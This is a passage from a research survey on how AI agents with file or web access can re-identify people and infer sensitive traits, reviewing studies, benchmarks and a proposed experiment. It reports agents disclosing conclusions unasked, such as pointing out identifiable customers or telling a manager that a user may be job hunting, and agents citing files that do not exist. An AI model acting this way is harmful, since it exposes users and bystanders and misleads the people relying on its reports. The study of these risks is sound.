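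Ko and colleagues got similar results from search histories, which resemble what a browser stores. The histories came from AOL, which published its users' searches in 2006 with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories with many clues about places, jobs or interests, leaving out any in which people had searched for their own names, and gave them to an agent with web access. The researchers could confirm ten identities. Each confirmed name also linked that person to everything else in their history, including any searches about illness, debt or family trouble.

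### Naming the author of a text

A model that has already learned someone's writing style may be able to identify them without searching. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A blogger with a much smaller following repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are*, using a newly written description of a martial-arts move, a subject he had rarely mentioned online.

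These reports are anecdotal. The testers chose their own texts, did not count how often the model named the wrong person across a fixed set, and all had public writing from which a model could have learned their style. When Piper tried texts by friends who publish little, the model failed to identify them and sometimes named someone else in the same circle, an error that could have serious consequences for the person named.

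In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Their main dataset was 15,136 unpublished reviews that researchers had written anonymously for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. When it reported confidence of 25% or more on public texts, it was right 87% of the time.

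The study confirms Piper's guess about who is exposed. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 2% by people who had not posted there. Reviewers are unusually easy to identify, since most have published papers on the subjects they review. Desai and colleagues also had models rate how familiar each name was, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar.

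Both the content and the style of a text can reveal who wrote it. Given only topic keywords for 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time, compared with 76% when given the full text. Having another model rewrite texts to hide their authors' style lowered Opus 5.5's success rate on Reddit comments from 17% to 10%, but barely protected well-known fiction writers.

### When the owner's name is already known

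On most personal computers, the account name and e-mail settings usually show who the owner is, so nobody needs to piece together 33 bits to identify them. Re-identification matters there in more specific situations.

A person may write under a pseudonym and keep the drafts in the same home directory as their signed letters. An agent that opens both can connect them by their location, without comparing writing styles. Desai and colleagues saw something similar in an early run, when Claude Code quoted the account holder's e-mail address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. They ran nearly all their later tests outside the coding tool to keep such details from the model. If an agent mentions the pseudonym and the real name in one message, the damage is hard to reverse. Narayanan and Shmatikov point out that once someone has tied a record to a real name, any later pseudonym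 linked to the same record is exposed too.

Other people in the files may also be anonymous, and an agent may be able to identify them. Suppose a manager's computer holds anonymous comments from a staff survey, along with years of e-mail from the twelve people who could have written them. Picking one person out of twelve takes fewer than 4 bits of information, which a favourite phrase and a mention of night shifts could supply. In a comparable case, Ko and colleagues removed names from 30 ChatGPT conversations that came from a group of at most 12 people. An agent with web access correctly named one member but could not identify anyone from the other conversations.

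Shared computers narrow the pool of candidates further. In a household of four, 2 bits of information are enough to identify who made a search. Almost any clue favours someone in a group this small, so an agent can always name a most likely person, and a school timetable or a late hour may seem to settle the question even when the evidence is very weak.

Datasets that their holders consider anonymous are perhaps the most serious case. An analyst may keep customer records with the names removed to make them safe to use, while the same computer holds invoices, contact lists and correspondence about the same customers. An agent with access to those files already has the second source that an outsider would have to find to identify the customers.

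Ko and colleagues tested whether agents make such links without being asked. They built pairs of small tables, one anonymous and one with identifiers, in which exactly one person appeared in both. The user asked only for an ordinary analysis of customers in general, such as checking whether those who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still pointed out the person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. The matching was easy because each table had only ten records, and the agents had good reason to compare the tables because the tasks required both.

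## Inferring personal attributes with language models

An agent can estimate characteristics that a person's records do not state, such as age, income or religion. Researchers call this attribute inference. It doesn't require knowing the person's name. For example, an advertiser can use a guess that someone is pregnant without finding out who she is.

Computers could predict personal attributes long before language models existed, but they needed separate labelled data for each attribute. A language model can try to infer many attributes from one instruction. Its accuracy is harder to establish than the published figures suggest.

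### Before language models

Earlier systems learned from labelled examples. To predict political views from Facebook Likes, researchers collected the Likes of many people whose views they already knew, then trained a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with which answer. Predicting religion took another set of labels and another classifier. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that Likes could reveal private traits, and others found similar signals in search logs and public Spotify playlists, as Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Ads Become Profiles*. Also in 2013, Zhou and colleagues inferred the identity, location and diseases of Android users from unprotected system data on their phones.

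Language models use their general knowledge to connect clues to personal traits. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where this unusual traffic manoeuvre is common. It had not been trained specifically to locate people from their complaints about traffic.

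Staab and colleagues also compared this general knowledge with task-specific training. They gave GPT-4 a few facts about a person from US census data and asked it to predict another, without showing it any examples. For each attribute, they also trained a classifier on about 100,000 other records. GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing the most common answer and nearly matched the classifiers on place of birth, income and sex. In another test, it inferred an author's gender from 100 tweets with 90% accuracy. The best system in a 2018 competition, which was trained for that task, reached 82%, though on a different sample of authors.

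### Eight attributes from Reddit comments

The main experiment in *Beyond Memorization* is the starting point for most later research. Staab and colleagues took 520 public Reddit profiles, containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes, how certain they were, and how hard each attribute was to infer. While labeling, they could search the web and see which forum a comment came from. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of, then gave nine models only the comments and their dates and asked for three ranked guesses at each attribute.

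GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the labels.

| Attribute | Labels | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

At least one of the model's three guesses was right for 95.2% of labels. That figure overstates the model's ability, because some attributes had few possible answers. Relationship status had only four, and sex had only two, so if the first guess at sex was wrong, the second had to be right.

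Two people spent 112 hours labelling the profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. A patient reader could always have worked out where a stranger lived, but few people would have taken the time to do it for hundreds.

The accuracy figures measure how often the model's answers matched the conclusions of careful readers. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether those conclusions were correct. If a woman's comments led both the readers and the model to think she was a man, the test counted the model's answer as right.

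The labels also cover only the easier part of the problem. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible values, and the researchers were confident about just 26% of them, even though they had picked forums where people tend to reveal these attributes. The experiment does not show how often a model would be right about the rest, for which human readers found too little evidence. So the 85.5% figure does not measure how often a model could work out a random person's income or education from their writing.

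Some labels required no inference because the writer had stated the attribute directly. Staab and colleagues put about a quarter of the labels in the easiest class, which includes an example of a writer who mentions having a master's degree. To see how much such statements mattered, they used a commercial tool to remove names, places, dates, ages and numbers from the comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. Across the five attributes that the tool covered, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 78% to 64% on labels of medium difficulty. The tool left regional slang and similar clues in place, and GPT-4 could still use them.

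Because real profiles are scarce and risky to share, many later researchers have used SynthPAI, a collection of invented comments by invented people whose attributes are known. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed some of these comments to 240 Americans and asked which attributes a model could infer. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite the comments to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. People advised to keep revealing files away from an agent may therefore not recognize which files those are. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested an automatic defense that cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on open-source models, partly by adding a short string to the text that makes a model refuse.

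### Inference from the ads a person is shown

Much of what a computer stores about its user is not the user's own writing, but even the advertisements in a browser's cache can be informative. Facebook shows people ads they are likely to respond to, so a long series of ads reflects what Facebook has learned about a person.

Chen, Tag and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer people's personal attributes from the ads Facebook showed them. They used ads recorded between 2021 and 2023 by a browser plug-in that 891 Australian volunteers had installed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each of about 435,000 ads, summarized what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. The researchers could check the profiles against a questionnaire the volunteers had filled in.

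The researchers concluded that the model reconstructs private attributes accurately and beats strong baselines. One baseline always gave the most common answer in the Australian population. But the volunteers were unlike that population. Most were men, and only 3% preferred the conservative Coalition, which was the baseline's answer for everyone. A baseline that gave the most common answer among the volunteers would be harder to beat, and it can be worked out from the study's breakdown of participants.

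| Attribute | Commonest answer in the population | Commonest answer among volunteers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 36% | 64% | 75–76% |
| Age, seven brackets | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Employment | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Education | 22% | 42% | 44–45% |
| Party preference | 3% | 37% | 40–42% |
| Income, twelve brackets | 9% | 16% | 9% |

The ads clearly helped with age and gender. The model doubled the baseline score for age, and its average error was less than one bracket. For education and party preference it beat the baseline by only a few points, and for income it did worse than guessing the same answer for every volunteer.

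This comparison is demanding because an outsider would not know beforehand that the volunteers were mostly Labor and Green voters. Accuracy also misses some of what the model learned. Always answering "Labor" is right 37% of the time but never identifies a Green voter. That strategy would score about 11% on macro F1, which counts each party equally, while the model scored 24% to 26%. The ads therefore carry some political information, but far too little to tell how one person votes.

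Chen and colleagues also argue that a single browsing session is enough for useful profiling. Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right in 59% of sessions, but always guessing "male" would have been right for 64% of the people in the group. Newer models did better on a sample of 100 sessions. GPT-5 reached 76%, compared with an average of 74% for six human judges.

### Chat logs, search histories and phones

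Transcripts of conversations with AI systems are among the most personal files on many computers. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people stated such facts about themselves, then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, infer those facts from the remaining messages.

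The researchers scored the results with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 for each group, then averages the scores, weighted by group size. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. An older kind of classifier, trained on labelled examples, scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48. The language model's advantage over this classifier was large for country, where general knowledge helps most, and almost zero for age. Some of the clues to country were also very simple, such as writing in Portuguese.

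For 212 of the Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories, which resemble what a browser keeps. From Google searches, Llama scored 0.90 for gender, 0.75 for religion, 0.62 for income and 0.46 for voting preference. The gender score calls for caution because 82% of this group were men, so always answering "man" would have scored 0.74. The religion score does too, because always answering "Hindu" would have scored about 0.71 if the group was four-fifths Hindu, like India as a whole.

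The best source depended on the attribute. ChatGPT logs revealed the most about age, education and voting, while searches revealed more about gender, religion and income. An agent with ordinary file access may find both on the same machine.

*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) examined inferences closer to the sensitive facts that people worry about. The researchers built an app that took ten photos, the contact list, the calendar and the current location from a phone, and had language models draw conclusions about the owner. Each of the 465 participants rated five conclusions. About one in nine conclusions concerned physical or mental health, including one that correctly identified a participant's ADHD and the medication they took for it.

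Participants rated 49% of the conclusions accurate, 17% somewhat accurate, and 31% inaccurate, with more than half of the inaccurate ones rated extremely inaccurate. Asking people about themselves is a better check than asking researchers to read their comments, but the ratings also depend on what the conclusions claim. Nearly a quarter were about "you or someone close to you", which makes them true of many more people than conclusions about the user alone. Others repeated what a file already said, such as the number of an insurance policy. Radway and colleagues point out that data brokers are right only 24% of the time about age and gender combined. That is a different task, so the comparison does not show how many of the app's conclusions a person could have reached by guessing.

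### A profile from a name and an employer

An agent with web access can find clues about a person on its own. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from X. The models looked up the accounts and predicted the demographics of 1,384 survey participants with accuracy the researchers call reasonable.

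In the most ambitious test of this kind, *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts with a person's name and main affiliation. It searches the web, discards irrelevant results, reads the remaining pages and pictures, and keeps a list of facts that it extends and corrects as it goes. It uses what it has found so far to choose its next searches.

The study's summary combines figures from different models in its claim of over 90% factual accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person, and the 10-minute time is for OpenAI models.

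| Test | Facts per person | Facts that were true | Minutes per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 researchers, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 |
| 30 researchers, GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 |
| 30 researchers, GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 |
| 30 researchers, human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 |
| 30 volunteers, GPT-4.1 | 68 | 92% | 6 |

The first four rows cover computer scientists who agreed to take part, and reviewers checked every fact by hand. Academics publish a lot about themselves under their own names, so Chen and colleagues treat them as close to a worst case. The volunteers in the last row had more varied backgrounds and checked the facts about themselves.

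Accuracy here means the share of the agent's facts that were true. It does not measure how much of a person's life the agent found, and a conference paper and a medical condition are counted equally. Accomplishments and online accounts were the most common kinds of fact, and many of these can be collected without any inference. Even at 92% accuracy, a profile of 68 facts contains about five false ones, and nothing in the profile shows which they are.

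Some conclusions did go well beyond collecting. For one volunteer, the agent combined the locations of weekday café visits, weekend posts from another city and the prices of the restaurants in both. It worked out the volunteer's weekly journey and where their family lived, and estimated their income. The volunteer confirmed all of this and was shocked by it, because no single source contained it. This is mosaic inference from public posts. (An agent that can search a whole disk has far more to combine.)

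### Stereotypes and confidence

A model's general knowledge includes generalizations about groups of people. In the ChatGPT logs, Llama correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed none of the 59 participants aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its answers and found that it inferred that users were male from technical topics, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English and young from modern interests. It identified only 53% of the Pakistani participants as Pakistani, often placing the others in the United States or Britain.

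Such generalizations can raise a model's overall score while making it consistently wrong about particular people. If most of the users who ask about Linux are men, a model that answers "man" for all of them is usually right but wrong about every woman. The model applies a likelihood ratio it learned from one population to people from another. More data of the same kind may not help, because each additional technical question from a female engineer can make the model more confident that she is a man.

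In one explanation from the phone study, the model inferred a participant's politics from how the neighbourhood voted, and cited the area's reputation for inclusivity to support a guess about the participant's sexuality. An agent that reports such a guess is using information about the neighbours to describe the person.

Ideally, a model would give no answer when the evidence is this weak. *DAIQ* (2025) describes a test of this in which researchers give models questions that contain no clue to who wrote them and ask for the writer's likely demographics. The only correct response is to abstain. The accuracy tests described above are less able to detect answering without evidence, because most of them ask for an answer every time and give no credit for declining.

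A model that does answer should at least report its confidence. A model is calibrated if the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time. None of the attribute-inference studies above measured this. (Chen and Tag's group use "calibration" to mean the size of the errors in guessing age.) Desai and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence helped to separate its right guesses from its wrong ones when it guessed who wrote a text, but that may not hold for guesses about illness or income. The phone app gives some reason for doubt, because its final step selected the conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, and participants still rejected almost a third of them.

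### Why most positives for a rare trait are false

Researchers have mostly tested attributes such as gender and age, where each possible answer is true of many people. The facts that do the most harm when exposed are often rare, and a model that performs well on common attributes can still be wrong most of the time when it infers that someone has a rare one.

Suppose that 1% of people have a certain illness, and that a model reading their files flags 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. These rates are assumptions, because none of the studies above measured them for a rare condition. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the model flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 who are well. Of the 585 people it flags, only 90, or about 15%, are ill.

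The model's accuracy is still 95%, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly. Answering "not ill" for everyone would be 99% accurate but would find no patients. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model detects a rare trait, and a study of such a trait should report how many of the people the model flagged had it. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, about 95% of those the same model flagged would be ill.

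The 15% figure also applies to an agent that reads only one person's files. If it flags its user and writes that they probably have the illness, it will be wrong about 85% of the time unless it has other evidence.

The model would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the people who are well to be right about even half of the people it flags. Llama failed to recognize 11% of the men in the ChatGPT logs as men, although it had months of their conversations.

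## Reconstructing a person's life from a whole file system

In most of the studies above, researchers chose the material and gave it to the model. An agent on a personal computer starts with little more than a list of folders. It has to work out which of thousands of files matter, read them, decide who each one is about and combine what it finds. It can fail at any of these steps, so a high score on prepared comments or search histories doesn't show how much an agent would learn from a whole disk.

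Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on complete personal computers. Agents inferred habits that weren't recorded in any single file on both benchmarks, but not reliably. Neither benchmark covers much of the records that software writes to disk automatically. The closest evidence about those records comes from digital forensics, the examination of computers and phones for investigations and court cases.

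### Three computers and their owners

*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three composite computers built from real people's files. Yang and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people about how they use their computers, kept only those with at least 500 files of their own and at least three months of activity, and merged their files. The computers belong to Bei, a student who makes videos; Adam, a legal executive; and Victoria, a senior financial analyst. Together the computers hold over 2,000 files and 42.4 GB of data. Yang and colleagues replaced names with consistent pseudonyms. They also added some public legal and financial documents, because people rarely keep confidential work papers on personal devices.

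The benchmark has 581 questions. Most test "factual retention", Yang and colleagues' term for finding something the files state, such as which course a set of notes comes from. The rest are profiling questions, which require an agent to combine files to infer a habit, preference or way of working, reconstruct a past day, or plan around a clash of appointments as the owner would. The published percentages imply that there are only 60 profiling questions, 20 for each computer. For instance, the best system scored 35%, 55% and 55% on these questions across the three computers, which is 7, 11 and 11 out of 20.

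One profiling question is about how a file system's owner copes with stress, and the answer is regular morning runs, except on Wednesdays. An agent can infer this by combining a half-marathon training plan, running logs, a chat about legal-aid work on Wednesdays, diary entries about feeling tense after a missed run, a voice memo, and a photo of running gear laid out the night before. This resembles mosaic inference, and the conclusion is close to health information.

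Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

| System | Profiling questions right, of 60 | Profiling accuracy | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent mode | 29 | 48.3% | 62.8% |
| Terminal agent, GPT-5.2 | 18 | 30.0% | 48.2% |
| Standard retrieval | 16 | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Terminal agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Search agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 20.0% | 38.7% |
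| Search-R1 | 3 | 5.0% | 25.3% |

Yang and colleagues connected ChatGPT's agent mode, a commercial product, to the files through its normal interface. The terminal agents worked in a closed test environment, where the model could list files and request their text, images or metadata. Standard retrieval searches once for passages that resemble the question and gives them to a model, while the search agent and Search-R1 can search repeatedly before they answer.

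Agent mode did best because it kept listing folders and reading files, and tried another approach when an early guess failed. It often took 10 to 15 minutes per question and sometimes had to start again after producing an incomplete answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the results because it couldn't work reliably with the file system or long documents, so its absence is weak evidence of how well it draws inferences.

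These scores are imprecise. With 60 questions, 29 right answers are consistent with a true rate between about 36% and 61%, and 18 right answers are consistent with a true rate between about 20% and 43%. The scores are even less certain as estimates for people in general, because all the questions concern the same three owners.

Results also differed greatly between owners. Agent mode answered 90.3% of the factual questions about Adam but only 31.2% of those about Bei. About 80% of Adam's files are documents, many of them formal and clear about who did what. Two-thirds of Bei's are images, videos and recordings, and more friends and other people appear in them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of interpreting a computer's files depends more on how disordered they are and how many people appear in them than on their subject matter. An untidy disk may therefore protect its owner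 somewhat, though part of that protection lasts only as long as models are poor at interpreting images and sound.

Some right answers may not have come from the files. Yang and colleagues also used an F1 score to compare the files each system retrieved with the smallest set that supports the answer. On profiling questions, the GPT-5.2 agent got 30.0% of answers right but had an F1 score of only 11.1%. The researchers suspect that it sometimes relied on general knowledge. For example, without opening any files, a model could guess that a busy lawyer deals with stress by exercising regularly. The agent may also have used other files that support the same answer, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't show how many answers were guesses.

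### Wrong files, invented files and a pet

Yang and colleagues illustrate the failures with an example in which the owner of the files asks what they usually do each week for their health. The answer is spread across calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails.

Standard retrieval returned Walmart's annual report, probably because company filings also contain the word "health", and concluded there was no relevant evidence. Search-R1 gave generic health advice, although the file system contained the owner's health files. The GPT-5.2 agent named a health journal that did not exist and reported that it couldn't open it. Agent mode found real health records but described the routine of the owner's pet.

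A single example can't show how common each failure is, but the failures have different consequences for privacy. When an agent searches the wrong files and gives up, the owner's routine stays private. An invented file is worse than an unsupported guess, because readers are likely to assume that a named file exists. Confusing two family members may do more harm than confusing a person with their pet, which is fairly harmless.

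None of the systems had a final step that checked whether the files supported the answer. Yang and colleagues recommend adding one, along with a running record of which people and animals appear in the files. Both changes would make an agent more useful to its owner and make its conclusions about the owner more accurate, including any that the owner would prefer it not to draw.

### What HippoCamp leaves out

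The HippoCamp benchmark hardly tests the caches, system histories and configuration files that make up most local artifacts. Yang and colleagues removed the files that operating systems and applications generate automatically, including caches, temporary files, search indexes and the remains of deleted files. They also removed embedded details that could identify someone, such as author names, device numbers and coordinates. A few logs survived, and one question about Adam's working habits draws on records of which files he opened.

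The second limit is that its profiling questions are more about routines and preferences than about illness, religion, sexuality or debt. This is partly because Yang and colleagues protected their volunteers by having them check that no sensitive information remained in the processed files. That precaution was right, but it means the benchmark can't show how often an agent would find the facts people most want to hide.

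Several other choices probably made the task easier than it would be on an ordinary computer. Yang and colleagues accepted only people whose key personal facts appeared in at least two independent files, so every question has an answer that the files support. The agent also knows from the question what to look for. Of the 581 questions, 354 (61%) need only one file, so they can't test whether an agent combines evidence from several.

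The scores are also out of date. The project page, Nanyang Technological University's *HippoCamp*, lists the best system as a product from July 2025.

### A desktop for Michael Scott

*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the problem of volunteers' privacy by inventing a person's whole digital life. It provides a Linux desktop for Michael Scott, the manager in the American television comedy *The Office*, with working imitations of 17 web services, including a bank, an email service and a food-delivery app. The desktop holds 1,812 bank transactions, 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and a browser history of 10,746 page visits. HippoCamp mostly lacks browser history.

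A program generated all these records from a single description of Michael's life, so one event appears in several places. For a dinner with a woman named Holly, it created a restaurant reservation, a bank charge, a calendar entry, a chat message asking a colleague what to wear, and web searches for romantic restaurants and how to be charming at dinner. Like the traces of a single booking described earlier, these records are not independent evidence. An agent that opened the chat also wouldn't need to infer anything, because Michael says there that he is taking Holly to dinner.

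Jang and colleagues adapted 184 tasks from requests by users of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Eleven of them require an agent to infer a habit that no record states, such as how much Michael usually tips for food delivery. Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 9 of these 11 tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 5. Each agent attempted each task once, so another run could easily change these counts. The tipping task is simpler than a typical mosaic, because an agent can answer it by averaging many records of the same kind. An agent that infers hospital treatment from a calendar block, a map and a page about leave has to connect records that have little in common.

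Across all 184 tasks, Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3%. Opus 4.6's rate fell from 66% on tasks that involve one application to 36% on those that involve seven or more. This decline is weak evidence that agents can't combine many sources to learn about a person, because the tasks mostly measure whether an agent finishes a job. An agent that reads Michael's bank records but doesn't save the spreadsheet fails the task. Of the 884 failures that Jang and colleagues classified, about three-quarters occurred because an agent stopped too early or never opened an application it needed, and only 31 because it invented data about him.

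Newer models do better. On July 15, Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking, listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 62.0% and GPT-5.6-sol at 55.4% on the full set of tasks. It listed GPT-5.5 at 45.1%, well above the 29.3% in the original paper, so the fair comparison for GPT-5.6-sol is with the leaderboard score, an improvement of about 10 points. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 4.6 (58.2%) but had twice as many steps, so the difference is hard to interpret. The leaderboard gives no separate scores for inferring habits.

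Agents at the end of 2026 may perform better than the published scores on either benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models in November's authorship study, is newer than any model on the July leaderboard.

### What forensic examiners learn from system records

Forensic examiners have long used the records that HippoCamp leaves out. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists browsing and search histories, location records, file dates and version histories, system event logs, and records of which applications a person used. Examiners link these records by time, shared features, who communicated with whom, and who owned a device or account. According to the paper, investigators of data breaches and corporate sabotage have used system logs to disprove false accounts of events.

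Examiners mainly use these records to establish events, such as that someone logged in late one evening, opened a customer list and copied it to another device. Concluding that the person was about to change jobs requires a further inference, and the records may fit other explanations equally well, just as Dana's parking map fits an evening class. System records do sometimes support conclusions about a person, as in the 2013 study that inferred Android users' diseases.

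An agent runs on a computer that its owner has already unlocked, while a forensic examiner may have to break in first. After the 2019 shooting at a US naval base in Pensacola, FBI experts spent months repairing the attacker's damaged phones and getting past their encryption. But an agent has less data to work with, because examiners often copy the whole disk and the contents of memory, including areas that an ordinary account cannot read. Murtuza assumed this fuller access when he examined programs for running local models. The prompts he recovered were in plain text and needed no interpretation, so they show how much a computer stores about its user but not how well a model can infer what isn't stored.

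Murtuza also points out that an examiner must keep the analysis within the limits of the warrant. A user who asks an agent to free up disk space usually hasn't set comparable limits.

How well language models do this work is less clear. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) summarizes benchmark results, citing a 2025 study by Cherif and colleagues. In these benchmarks, models could recall facts about forensics, but they failed at tasks with several steps and described files that weren't in the evidence. The GPT-5.2 agent made the last kind of error when it named a health journal that didn't exist.

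*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) describes a more limited use, in which a model extracts items such as names, phone numbers and search queries from a device's data and gives each a confidence score. The system discards items that score below 5. The model also "reconstructs missing values", so some of the output may be guesses. Each item keeps an identifier that links it to its source, so an examiner can check what the device recorded. Judging what a search query implies about the person who typed it is much harder than extracting the query.

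No one appears to have directly measured that second ability on system artifacts. HippoCamp removed most of these artifacts, MyPCBench has only 11 tasks about unstated habits, and the forensic work mainly covers finding evidence and reconstructing events.

### An experiment that would measure it

Such an experiment would measure how often an agent with ordinary file access reaches true and false conclusions about people from each kind of artifact, and how much combining the artifacts helps. Researchers would question the agent directly. Measuring how often an agent discloses such conclusions during an unrelated task would require a separate test. The design below builds on the two benchmarks and adds several controls.

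Testing this ability requires computers whose owners' facts are already known. Some could belong to volunteers who fill in a confidential questionnaire before the agent starts. They would have to report which conditions and circumstances do not apply to them as well as which do, so that researchers could count the agent's false conclusions. Removing sensitive files, as HippoCamp did, would defeat the purpose of the test. The agent could instead run on the volunteer's own machine with a local model, so that only the scores leave it. Even then, people would be less likely to volunteer the more they had to hide.

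Synthetic owners avoid that problem and allow a cleaner comparison. Researchers could generate two versions of Dana's laptop from the same description, changing only whether she is having hospital treatment or taking the evening class next door. Over many such pairs, the agent's detection rate is the share of patients it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of students it flags. But synthetic computers contain only the traces their designers thought of. If an agent did much better on them than on volunteers' machines, the synthetic clues would probably be clearer than real ones.

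Researchers should then give the agent each class of artifact alone and in combination with others. Six classes, such as browser histories, command histories, recent-file lists, application settings, photo metadata and calendars, form 63 combinations. Testing 13 of them would answer the main questions: each class alone, all six together, and each set of five. Researchers should compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

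Suppose an agent with a 1% false-alarm rate finds 10% of patients from browser histories, its best single source, and 45% from all six classes of files combined. If it still finds 44% without the command history, blocking only the command history would protect almost nobody.

The increase from 10% to 45% would not all come from mosaic inference. The agent might need only the calendar for one patient and only the photos for another, which would raise the combined rate even if it never connected two files. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to check, for each person, whether the agent reached the conclusion from the combined files but not from any single class. That check would still miss mosaics within a class, such as five searches that are revealing only when read together.

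Asking the same model the same questions without access to the computer would show how much the files contribute. This base-rate guesser would be given only a few ordinary facts, such as the owner's age, occupation and country. If it also answers "regular exercise" when asked how the owner handles stress, an agent that gave the same answer after searching the disk should get no credit for the search. On HippoCamp, this test could show how many of the GPT-5.2 agent's 18 right answers a model could reach without the files.

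The scoring should also reward an agent for declining to answer when the evidence is weak. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*c*. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − *c*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* = 9, answering beats abstaining only when the agent is more than 90% likely to be right. An agent that answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right scores 60 − 360 = −300, while one that answers only 30 and gets 29 right scores 29 − 9 = 20. Plain accuracy over all 100 questions would put the first agent far ahead, at 60% to 29%. The rule works only if many of the questions cannot be answered from the files and the agent is reasonably well calibrated.

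Three composite owners or one fictional manager are far too few to measure an agent's errors about rare facts, such as an uncommon illness, for which even a 1% false-alarm rate is high. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to test the agent on about 300 people without the illness and find no false alarms, because an agent with a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of producing none. They could recruit extra patients to measure how often the agent detects the illness, but would then have to recalculate the share of flags that are correct for a population in which the illness is rare.

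For each conclusion, the agent should list the files it relied on. Researchers could then check that the files exist. They could also remove those files and run the agent again to test whether the conclusion depends on them. Agents vary from one run to the next, so each test needs several runs.

Finally, the experiment should score conclusions about other people separately from those about the owner. An agent might be right about the owner 80% of the time but about the owner's family only 30% of the time, and a single average would hide this. Researchers should also count how often the agent finds a real fact but assigns it to the wrong person, as agent mode did with the pet. This part of the experiment would have to use mainly synthetic computers, because the friends and colleagues whose messages are on a volunteer's machine have not agreed to take part.

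## Sensitive conclusions that agents disclose unasked

In most studies so far, researchers asked a model to infer something about a person. People usually ask their agents for something else, such as an expense report. The risk then depends on whether the agent can infer a sensitive fact, whether it does so unasked, and whether it passes the fact on.

A model that is good at inference may not reveal what it infers unless asked. In the tests by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5 was better than Claude 4.5 at identifying Netflix subscribers from two ratings, but much less likely to point out an identifiable customer when nobody had asked.

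### A test built around unrequested conclusions

In the earlier expense-report example, the agent needed only the details of a lunch, but it also told the user's manager that the user may be looking for another job. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it about the user's plans.

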